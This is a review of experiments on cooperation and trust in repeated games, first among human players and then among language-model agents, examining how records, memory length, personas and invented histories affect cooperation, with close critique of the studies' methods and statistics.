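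Some groups switched halfway through between fixed and changing partners, and their earlier habits did not last. Students who had learned to cooperate with fixed partners stopped almost immediately when their partners began to change. Those who had been defecting on strangers cooperated as soon as they had regular partners.

In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would cooperate in a single round. A third said they never would, which is the selfish answer. Only one would have cooperated whatever the others did. The rest would cooperate only if enough others did. Those willing to cooperate at all required an average of eight others to do so.

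The students then played repeated games with random partners and predicted before each round how many others would cooperate. This comes close to a direct test of trust because it records what people expected as well as what they did. Among those willing to cooperate, the stated requirement and the prediction together matched their actual moves 84% of the time. However, these students defected in 93.5% of rounds, so always guessing defection would have been more accurate. Still, the answers suggest that many defected because they expected others to, and would have cooperated in a more cooperative group.

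In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari (2009) got more cooperation from anonymous strangers. Their groups had four members, δ was 0.95, and the payoffs were equivalent to 2.33, 2, 1 and 0.67, so a player gained only a third of a point by defecting. Cooperation in groups of four was stable from game to game and somewhat higher than one would expect even with fixed partners. In a group of 14, it was lower and closer to the level expected in a single round.

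This doesn't show that the small groups were using contagion, because with payoffs this favorable, many people cooperate even in a single round. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, a later analysis of anonymous groups classified 34% of strategies as unconditional cooperation and another 34% as grim trigger or tit for tat. Of these, only grim trigger and tit for tat punish anyone. *Cooperative Strategies in Groups of Strangers*, which also studied anonymous groups of four, found that grim trigger described the groups' overall behavior well but not that of individuals, so a group can appear to enforce a norm even when its members follow different rules.

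### Does a record help?

In the Pittsburgh experiment, showing students their partner's last move or last average payoff raised cooperation from 7.5% to about 17%. Only the increase for the average payoff was statistically significant. I would give that difference little weight, since the average cooperation rates were almost identical.

 The last-move record had only three sessions behind it, and their cooperation rates ranged from 9% to 28%.

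The weak effect fits Clark and colleagues' proof that, with payoffs like these, a record of a player's own actions gives selfish players no strict reason to treat cooperators and defectors differently. The average payoff gives a little more context. An average of 10 cents shows that both players defected, which might have been a justified punishment, but an average of 15 doesn't show which of the two cheated.

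A record can be more useful in a trust game, where a player who refuses to invest in a likely cheat protects her own money in the same round. John Duffy and his coauthors found in 2013 that information about past behavior significantly increased both investment and fair returns among randomly matched players. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the payoffs may not fully explain the different results.

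People also respond to records when selfish players would have no reason to. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski found in 2000 that donors gave more often to people who had given to others. In an experiment by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels, randomly chosen donors decided whether to give a stranger a large sum or keep a small one. The game had a known last round, so selfish donors should never have given. Yet Duffy and Ochs report that when giving was expensive, people gave much more with a record of the other player's past than without one.

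This effect may fade. In an experiment by Steven Schwartz and his coauthors, showing people their partner's history made a large difference to cooperation at first, but cooperation declined as players gained experience. Donors may also use only part of the information in a record. Milinski and others reported in 2001 that people judged recipients mostly by whether they had given before, and paid little attention to whether a refusal had been deserved.

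A record of past moves isn't much use unless it identifies who made them. Camera and Casari let some groups of four see everyone's moves without names, and let others see who had made each move. By the last game, the groups with names cooperated significantly more than those without. The groups without names did no better than groups whose members saw only their own games.

The groups with names also show how people combine their own memories with a record. Dal Bó and Fréchette looked at how players' rate of cooperation in the second round varied with what their current partner had done in the first.

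| | Partner had cooperated | Partner had defected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the player herself | 96% | 40% | 56 points |
| With somebody else | 89% | 62% | 27 points |

People used both their own experience and what they saw happen to others, but their own experience mattered about twice as much. A player who had just been cheated was much less forgiving than one who had only seen someone else cheated. The figures cover one round in very small groups, so the balance could be different in a large market, where people rarely meet the same partner twice.

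Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels made a similar comparison in a simulated online market in 2004. Buyers and sellers traded as strangers without feedback, as strangers who could see feedback on a seller, or as fixed partners. Truthful feedback increased trade between strangers, but fixed partners still traded more, so feedback only partly replaced a continuing relationship.

### When the partner is a program

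Whether people cooperate can depend on whether their partner is a human or a machine, as well as on how they expect it to behave. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played with either a human or an AI agent in four well-known social dilemmas and a new game of reciprocity. People cooperated less with the AI because they were less willing to return the cooperation they expected from it, not because they distrusted it.

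A program's behavior can make up for this. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 participants played social dilemmas with language-model agents and could exchange messages with them. The experimenters gave the agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. The cooperative agents drew less, perhaps because people could take advantage of their unconditional kindness.

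People may treat machines differently in groups than in pairs. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, had groups of three people and one bot play a repeated public goods game online. Cooperation depended on how group members behaved, not on whether one of them was a machine. The difference from pairs might arise because a person who withholds money to exploit the bot in a public goods game also hurts the two other people.

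In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximized profit. People's cooperation varied with the type of algorithm, and a theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their cooperation better when the algorithm maximized profit.

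## Can language-model agents that see only one round develop trust?

Language-model agents that see only one round can't develop trust in a particular partner. A model whose prompt contains only the rules of the game is stateless, so nothing a partner did earlier can change how the model treats that partner. The model can still be strongly disposed to cooperate, because it gets expectations about people from its training. A developer's instructions can also make it kinder or more selfish.

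Experiments can show how much of agents' apparent trust is just a disposition to cooperate, and whether agents with memory use it to decide whom to trust.

### Generosity that looks like trust

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models play the first player in a one-round trust game, deciding how much of $10 to send and how much to keep. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, played as 53 invented people. The models mostly sent something and gave sensible reasons, so Xie and colleagues concluded that the models generally show trust.

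They also ran a version of the dictator game that was the same except that the second player couldn't return anything.

| Average amount sent | Second player can return money | Second player can't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

In the dictator game, a player can get nothing back, so any money sent is a gift. GPT-4 sent 91% as much in the dictator game as in the trust game, so at most a small part of what it sent in the trust game was due to an expectation of return. People sent 60% as much. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about trust games in general, noting that a player may "invest" out of unconditional altruism.

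In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Ou, Eikmans and colleagues had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play a similar game between November 2023 and January 2024. In a single round, each model sent about half of its points, as people did. ChatGPT-4 sent 23% when told to play as a selfish person and 73% when told to play as an unselfish one. Across their experiments, changing the persona made at least twice as much difference as changing the model. The persona instruction contained no information about the model's partner, so it could only have changed the model's disposition.

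Training can also change how much an agent trusts strangers. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles about how people use AI assistants. One set of articles described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who did the same tasks to exploit others. In trust games with strangers, the copies trained on helpful users expected more money back and sent more.

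These copies did learn from evidence, but only about people in general. In terms of the counting rule, training sets a model's prior. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes a way to measure this prior by building a chain of model responses whose distribution converges to it.

Agents without a history may not be disposed to cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found almost no cooperation among such agents in a public goods game and a trust game.

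### A hundred agents that can move away

In the experiment by Hishiki and colleagues, agents without a history cooperated the most. The hundred agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, and moved around their plane for 500 steps. In the main version, the prompt gave each agent a personality as scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers ran each setting ten times with personalities and three times without.

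| Encounters remembered per neighbour | Cooperation rate with personalities | Average number of neighbours with personalities | Cooperation rate without personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.7 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.5 | 50.9% |

Memory reduced cooperation in both versions, but far less when agents had no assigned personalities. Hishiki and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to cooperate, which guides the agents' behavior when they have no assigned personality. When personalities are assigned, some agents are disagreeable or anxious and tend to defect, and the other agents remember those defections.

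The agents in the first row could see each neighbour's latest move and get away from defectors, so they had a one-round public record and a way to act on it. Their result therefore doesn't show that agents cooperate best when they know nothing about each other. Avoiding defectors takes less information than punishing them, as Clark and colleagues showed for games with records.

The payoffs also gave agents a reason to leave. When two players both defected, each lost a point, while an agent with no neighbours lost nothing. So an agent surrounded by defectors was better off alone, and cooperators had good reason to cluster together.

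Accidents may explain part of the decline, because the simulation reversed 3% of moves at random. Suppose an agent has 17.6 neighbours, the average in the first row, and all of them mean to cooperate. If it sees only their latest moves, it has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one accidental defection. If it sees their last three moves, the chance rises to about 80%. An agent that reacts to any defection it sees will defect more often as its memory grows, even if its neighbours are no less trustworthy.

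Hishiki and colleagues instead suggest that the model interprets the past more negatively as the record gets longer. They used software to score the tone of sentences in which agents mentioned the past, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. The average fell from +0.60 with no history to −0.24 with three remembered encounters. It also fell, from +0.49 to −0.09, when they counted only the first 30 steps, which they take to mean that the negativity comes from the model and not from the state of the population. However, about half the agents began as defectors, so even the early histories contained many real defections, and a negative description of them could be accurate.

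### Deleting the evidence

If a stateless model distrusts an opponent only because of what its prompt contains, deleting the evidence should end the distrust. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues claimed that it didn't. They tested agents running on four models released in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash). Each agent played 20 rounds against a program that always defected, and only half the agents saw the history of the game.

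At round 14, the researchers either left the history unchanged, deleted the partner's defections, or cut the history to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell in every case. They concluded that the agents had settled into a pattern of retaliation that "persists even when its evidentiary basis is removed".

| Change in cooperation rate after round 14, in percentage points | All agents | Agents with a history | Agents without a history |
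|---|---|---|---|
| History left alone | −5.4 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Partner's defections deleted | −5.1 | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Last three rounds kept | −4.4 | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Last seven rounds kept | −7.0 | −9.2 | −4.9 |

In the control (first row), cooperation fell by 5.4 points even though the history was unchanged. Among agents that had a history, cooperation fell most in the control and least when the researchers deleted the defections, so deleting them, if anything, helped cooperation.

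But even that difference could be due to chance. The agents in the last column had no history to delete, so their results should be the same in all four rows, yet those results differ by up to 5.3 points. Each combination of model and settings was run only three times.

The agents' first move accounts for most of the decline in cooperation. Agents with a history all cooperated in the opening round, before they had seen their partner do anything, and almost none cooperated in the next. The opening round raises their average cooperation rate before the change to 16.8%. Without it, the average would have been about 10.4%, and the fall to 9.2% after the change would have been about 1.2 points instead of 7.6.

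Monoli and colleagues also report that agents retaliated after 92% of the partner's defections before the change and 93% after it. But the partner defected in every round, and the counts behind these figures show that they actually measure how often an agent that had just defected did so again.

The evidence was still available in any case. The partner kept defecting after round 14, so an agent that could see only three rounds still saw three defections. Half the agents also wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in their later prompts. These agents could read their earlier conclusion that the partner always defects, even after losing the record of moves.

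Monoli and colleagues attribute the continued defection to the agents' reflections. Cooperation did fall more among agents that wrote reflections, by 8.3 points compared with 2.7 among those that didn't. However, the gap was almost as large in the control, so we can infer little from it about what happens when evidence disappears. A stateless model can carry over only what remains in its prompt. If retaliation continued after the researchers deleted the moves, something else must have sustained it, whether the reflections, new defections or the model's own disposition.

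A better test would delete the reflections as well as the moves and have the partner start cooperating at round 14. If the agent's prompt were then identical to its first one, the agent would have to behave as it did in the first round.

### Memory that agents don't use

Giving a model a history doesn't guarantee that it will respond to its partner. In the study by Ou and colleagues, people who played six rounds with one partner sent about 14 percentage points more for every 10 points more that the partner had returned. For the same increase, ChatGPT-4 without a persona sent 0.3 points more, Bard sent 0.5 points less and Claude sent 2.3 points less. The models could have used the earlier rounds, which were in the conversation. But each model played both sides of five games in a single request, and it may have been making up plausible-looking games rather than responding to a partner.

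In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) avoided this problem by having models play ten rounds against a program that always returned the same share of what it received. They cleared the conversation after each round and told the model how many rounds were left and how much its partner had returned on average, so that average was the model's only memory of its partner.

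The table shows how much o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, earned as a share of the most they could have earned against each partner.

| Model and instruction | Partner returns nothing | Partner returns half | Partner returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, maximize profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximize profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
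| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | 57% | 99% | 98% |

A player who never sends anything would score 100%, 67% and 33% against these partners. o3-mini's play depended almost entirely on its instructions. When told to maximize profit, it sent almost nothing to anyone. When told to seek risk, it sent everything, even to a partner that never returned anything.

The profit-maximizing version had hardly any evidence, so it may not have been ignoring it. A player who sends nothing never finds out what the partner would have returned, so distrust can last forever in the usual trust game. DeepSeek-R1 avoided this by experimenting. In one transcript it decided to "test the waters by sending a small amount" and to send more if the partner returned some. Lack of evidence doesn't explain why the risk-seeking o3-mini kept sending all its money, since it could see that its partner had returned nothing.

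Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested whether five small open models, most released in 2023 and 2024, cooperate less when partners change. In the fixed-partner condition, both agents could see the earlier rounds. In the other condition, Gao and Raffo paired an agent with memory with one that had none, and told the agent with memory that its opponent would change from round to round.

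| Cooperation rate over 100 rounds | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B also cooperated at least 87% of the time in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed. People cooperated half as often when they couldn't expect to meet the same partner again, but none of the models showed a similar drop. Most seem to have been disposed to cooperate.

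This doesn't show that they would ignore a bad record. Qwen earned 300 points in each condition, or 3 per round, so its opponents must have cooperated every time. Qwen never had a defection to respond to, so a tit-for-tat player would have behaved the same way. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the opponent lost its memory when partners began to change. Gao and Raffo ran each model only once per condition, so Phi's increase could easily be chance.

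### Changing only the partner's record

An experimenter can separate trust from disposition by changing only the partner's record in the prompt. The record shows that the partner always cooperated in one version and always defected in another, with the length and wording otherwise the same. A third version has no record. The agent's own past moves should be the same in the first two versions, since otherwise the agent may just continue its own pattern.

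The agent's cooperation rate without a record measures its disposition, and the gap between the other two rates measures how much it responds to evidence. The test needs many repetitions because even with 100 independent choices per record and a cooperation rate near one half, the standard error of that gap is about 7 percentage points.

Chen (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in *Trust Between AI Agents*. Four agents each knew only one part of the four-part password they needed to escape from a room. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that announced a wrong password died, and if nobody announced a password, a random agent died. Three of the agents ran on the model Chen was testing, and the fourth followed a script. Agents that trusted their teammates could save coins by checking less.

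Chen compared a memoryless version of each model with versions that remembered earlier games. In one condition the scripted teammate was always right, and in another it was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten. The table leaves out games in which the teammate was wrong.

| Checks per game | No memory | Memory, teammate always right | Memory, teammate wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
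| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first column shows how cautious each model is by default. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than three times as many checks as GPT-5.4 mini. With memory and a reliable teammate, four of the models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%, a reduction Chen counts as trust.

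The last two columns better isolate the effect of the record, because agents had a memory in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked over four times as often after a single early failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same number of checks with or without that failure, so it may have learned that the team in general was reliable. But one failure in eleven games is still a good record, and a much worse one might have changed its behavior.

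Chen measured what agents did but didn't ask them for a numerical forecast of what their teammates would do. Kumar and colleagues measured both actions and forecasts. They gave their models a record of the other player's exchanges with previous participants, and in a separate request asked how much the model expected back if it sent all $10. In some versions, a random device decided how much to return, and its record showed the same amounts. The table shows how much the models sent after seeing a record of ten exchanges.

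| Model's training and who decides the return | Generous record | Exploitative record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful users, person decides | $8.6 | $4.3 | $4.3 |
| Exploitative users, person decides | $7.3 | $0.1 | $7.2 |
| Helpful users, device decides | $8.9 | $5.4 | $3.5 |
| Exploitative users, device decides | $9.0 | $7.2 | $1.8 |

Both models responded to the record, so neither was acting on disposition alone. The model trained on exploitative users was more suspicious of strangers but responded more strongly to a person's record. When the record was generous, this model sent almost as much as the other.

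Yet the amounts don't consistently follow the evidence. After only three exploitative exchanges, both models sent a person nothing. After ten, the model trained on helpful users sent $4.3, although the longer record was stronger evidence of a likely loss. The model trained on exploitative users sent $7.2 to a device that had returned very little, which makes no sense if the goal was to get the money back. A second model, OLMo 3.1, also sent more to a device than to a person with the same bad record, but its copy trained on helpful users sent the device more than its copy trained on exploitative users did.

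The models' forecasts didn't always match their choices either. When Kumar and colleagues described the other player as a regular user of AI assistants with a generous record, both models predicted that sending $10 would bring back about $15. Yet one sent about $8.6 and the other $3.7.

Agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) had a similar problem. They negotiated repeatedly and rated each other after every game, in one version using Jøsang and Ismail's formula. The ratings were accurate, but agents without guidance on how to use them did not get significantly better results than agents that ignored trust.

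## What do language-model agents do with a longer history?

Most language-model agents cooperate much more when they can see one or two earlier rounds than when they see none. Many lose a large part of that gain when they can see dozens of rounds. The loss depends partly on their strategies, because a long record reduces cooperation more in an agent that never forgives than in one that soon does.

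### Strategies against a remembered partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play short games against each other, simple programs and people. The models did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-4 was unforgiving. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it always defected after one bad experience, even if its partner then cooperated, as a grim-trigger player does. The 2023 version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* notes that a player has reason to forgive a single defection if it knows its partner sometimes makes mistakes.

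Two other early models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were more lenient in *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025), which tested models in 100-round games against programs that defected with various probabilities. Both cooperated more than people usually do and seldom retaliated against opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

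A more recent model, GPT-5.2, plays something close to tit for tat. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play against it at δ = 0.8, with payoffs that allow cooperation in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.35. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. GPT-5.2 then punished for longer than people do, so it seems to retain some of GPT-4's severity.

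People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it and in 84% when they could chat before the first round. When they could chat before every round, 40% of them played like unconditional cooperators, compared with 15% of people who had a human partner. Many of that 40% may have been willing to retaliate, but they had few defections to respond to.

Models' training data may include a lot about the prisoner's dilemma, and recognizing the game could affect how they play. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily five leading models cooperate when the wording doesn't resemble the game's usual presentation. Gao and Raffo called the two moves blue and yellow for a similar reason.

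*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. The agents saw the full history of the game and knew it would last ten rounds.

| Model | Overall cooperation rate | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
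| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and then always defected in the last round. Affonso points out that a selfish player with a reputation to protect behaves this way in the model by Kreps and his coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most last rounds, although cooperating then could bring no later reward. People cooperate in the last round only 10% to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

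Affonso illustrates the differences with round 7 of a game in which the partner has cooperated four times and then defected twice. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated anyway, reasoning that cooperation benefits both players in the long run. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated to maintain its reputation. GPT-5 Nano defected, citing the partner's two defections. All three had the same evidence, so an agent's memory alone doesn't determine its action.

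Affonso also found large changes between model generations. Google's models went from cooperating 8.3% of the time (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash), while OpenAI's went from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano). OpenAI's drop may reflect size as much as generation, since Nano models are the smallest OpenAI sells and the much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Whether a model knows when the game will end also matters. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts didn't include this number. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% until the end. The first version of the paper compared this with constant defection, the prediction for players who know which round is last. The second version withdrew the comparison because the models didn't know this.

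Instructions can outweigh differences between models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four recent models were instructed to produce strategies with a neutral, cooperative or aggressive attitude. Pairs of neutral strategies from the same model cooperated at least 88% of the time, while aggressive pairs cooperated at most 8% of the time, except those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cooperated 41% of the time.

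The evidence is less clear on how quickly models notice a change in their partner. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) switched the opponent's strategy partway through a game. In their results, the best model adjusted in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, yet they write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. Only ten people took part, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

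### Histories of zero to eighty rounds

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues varied the history length from 0 to 80 rounds and ran each setting three times. They used seven downloadable models released between 2023 and 2025. In each game, two or three copies of one model played each other and could see everyone's recent moves and payoffs. The prompt told the agents to maximize their long-run payoff and write out their reasoning before choosing, and it put the chance of another round at 99%.

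Three of their games were the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game and the simultaneous trust game. The payoffs were the same as before, except that those in the prisoner's dilemma differed by a factor of 100. The fourth was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower claim, and 2 points move from the player who claimed more to the player who claimed less. If Bob claims 5, Alice gets 6 by claiming 4, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both claim 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

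The table averages the results over all seven models.

| Rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| Public goods game | 14% | 73% | 78% | 70% | 58% | 51% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31% | 63% | 74% | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| Trust game | 4% | 51% | 58% | 52% | 33% | 23% |
| All four games | 23% | 72% | 77% | 68% | 60% | 50% |

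Cooperation more than tripled when agents could see one or two past rounds, then fell slowly as the history grew. Agents with 80 rounds of history still cooperated more than twice as often as agents with none. The decline, which Liu and colleagues call a "memory curse", reversed only about half of the initial gain in these averages.

The averages hide large differences between models and games.

| Rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
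|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | 2.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | 8.2% | 0% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 0.1% | 51.2% | 44.9% | 20.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
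| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 82.8% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3% | 100% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 98.3% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, one visible round raised Gemma's cooperation rate from 2.7% to 100.0%. Memory can't explain the whole increase, because in the first round there is nothing to remember. That rate allows at most one defection in all three games together, so Gemma must have cooperated in nearly every first round, when its only information was the prompt. The prompt now said that Gemma could see the most recent round, instead of zero rounds. Apparently this was enough to make Gemma play the game as a repeated one. In the public goods and trust games, one visible round had no effect on Gemma's cooperation, which began only when it could see two.

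Liu and colleagues sort their 28 combinations of model and game into 10 where cooperation stayed at 95% or more and 18 where it declined. They apply both labels somewhat loosely. Qwen's trust game counts as stable although its cooperation rate fell to 90.2% with ten visible rounds, and Mistral-7B's counts as declining although its rate only fell from 37.8% to 34.8%. Llama-4-Scout's traveler's dilemma also counts as stable, although its cooperation rate was 0.4% with one visible round. That rate understates how close the agents came to cooperating. They earned 4 points a round, so they must nearly always have claimed 4, one point below the threshold for cooperation.

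The decline affected only two of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with five in the public goods game, five in the traveler's dilemma and six in the trust game. In most of the prisoner's dilemma games without a decline, the agents cooperated in every round once they could see any history. Even an 80-round history therefore contained no defections, so these games can't show how the agents would have reacted to a long record of them.

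Three runs per setting are very few when runs can end up in opposite states. With 40 rounds of history visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. One run with nearly constant cooperation and two with almost none would produce roughly these figures.

### How many rounds did the agents play?

Liu and colleagues write that each game continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to a maximum of 500. Such games would last 99 rounds on average, and fewer than 1% would reach round 500. But every game seems to have run for 500 rounds, though the agents played on the assumption that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. The appendix describes cooperation rates over 500 rounds and quotes an agent's reasoning from round 500. The study also reports 378,000 pieces of reasoning, which is exactly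 one per round if each of the 756 games in the main experiment lasted 500 rounds.

The extra rounds make the decline look worse than it would have been in the game the prompt described, because agents that fall into mutual defection stay there for hundreds of rounds. Liu and colleagues also report payoffs with each round weighted by the chance that a game with δ = 0.99 would reach it. On the usual scale, where mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 1, GPT-OSS-20B's unweighted average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.89 with two visible rounds to 1.14 with 80. The weighted average fell from 1.93 to 1.34, a drop that is still large but about a fifth smaller.

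### What makes cooperation collapse?

Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent occasionally defects, its partner retaliates, and both moves stay in view for as long as the history lasts. An agent with a two-round history no longer sees these moves after two rounds of cooperation, while an agent with an 80-round history still sees them 80 rounds later. As defections accumulate in the prompt, the agent treats them as the normal pattern and keeps defecting.

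The agents' written reasoning contains examples of this. In the trust game with two visible rounds, Gemma decided to cooperate after a defection because cooperating might break the pattern. With 80 visible rounds, it noted in round 256 that its partner consistently defected, and it decided to keep defecting too for a steady 4 points. In the public goods game with 20 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B decided to contribute only if both other players contributed together. If all three players follow that rule, nobody contributes first and the group never recovers.

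Liu and colleagues tested the idea by counting words in all the reasoning. They counted forward-looking expressions, such as "long-term" and "maintain cooperation", and backward-looking ones, such as "betray" and "pattern", then calculated the forward-looking share of the total. With 80 visible rounds, this share averaged 0.50 where cooperation was stable and 0.34 where it had declined. In a second count, cooperative words in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning fell by 57% as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, and words about risk and betrayal also fell slightly.

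Word counts are weak evidence of what drives a decision. An agent that has chosen to cooperate will write about maintaining cooperation, so the count partly measures the choice it is supposed to explain. The backward-looking list also includes "consistently", which an agent may use to describe a partner's steady cooperation. Liu and colleagues therefore ran four experiments that changed something directly.

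#### Inventing a better past

In the first, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows cooperation rates in the trust game. The second column, from the main experiment, gives the rates when agents simply saw a shorter history.

| Model | Last 80 rounds, all real | Last 2 rounds only | 78 invented rounds, 2 real | 40 invented rounds, 40 real |
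|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% | 31.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% | 13.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% |

A long prompt alone is not enough to stop these models cooperating, since the invented cooperative histories had as many rounds as the real ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the record is what reduces cooperation. When they mixed invented defections into the invented cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 42% to 3%, while two models that always cooperated in that game continued to do so.

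All five models cooperated more when shown a false record of cooperation than when shown a short but true record. Besides removing bad evidence, the invented rounds therefore gave the agents a reason to trust partners who hadn't earned it. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate rose from 2% to 88%, which rules out a fixed tendency, but it isn't clear that the model was responding to its partner. The invented rounds showed both players cooperating, so an agent may have continued what looked like its own past behavior.

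#### Pairing short and long memories

Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter history cooperated more in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. They attribute the gap to the agent with the longer history, which they call a grudge-holder. However, player 1 had the short history in every pair, and the two roles in the trust game have different incentives, so part of the gap may come from the role.

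The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players are in the same position. When one agent with a short history joined two with long ones, it contributed more often than they did in GPT-OSS-20B (38% against 5%) and Mistral-7B (71% against 49%). In the other three models, the gap was about 5 points or less. Long histories didn't always reduce a group's contributions. Llama-4-Scout's groups contributed 83% of the time when all three agents had short histories, 90% when two had long ones, and 46% when all three had long ones.

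These results also show that three runs give only a rough estimate of the cooperation rate. For GPT-OSS-20B groups in which every agent saw 80 rounds, the study reports a rate of 5% in the main results and 21% in this experiment.

#### Removing the written reasoning

In the third experiment, the agents gave their choices without reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned, and Gemma cooperated 100% of the time in the traveler's dilemma, compared with 35%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the drop in cooperation caused by a longer history.

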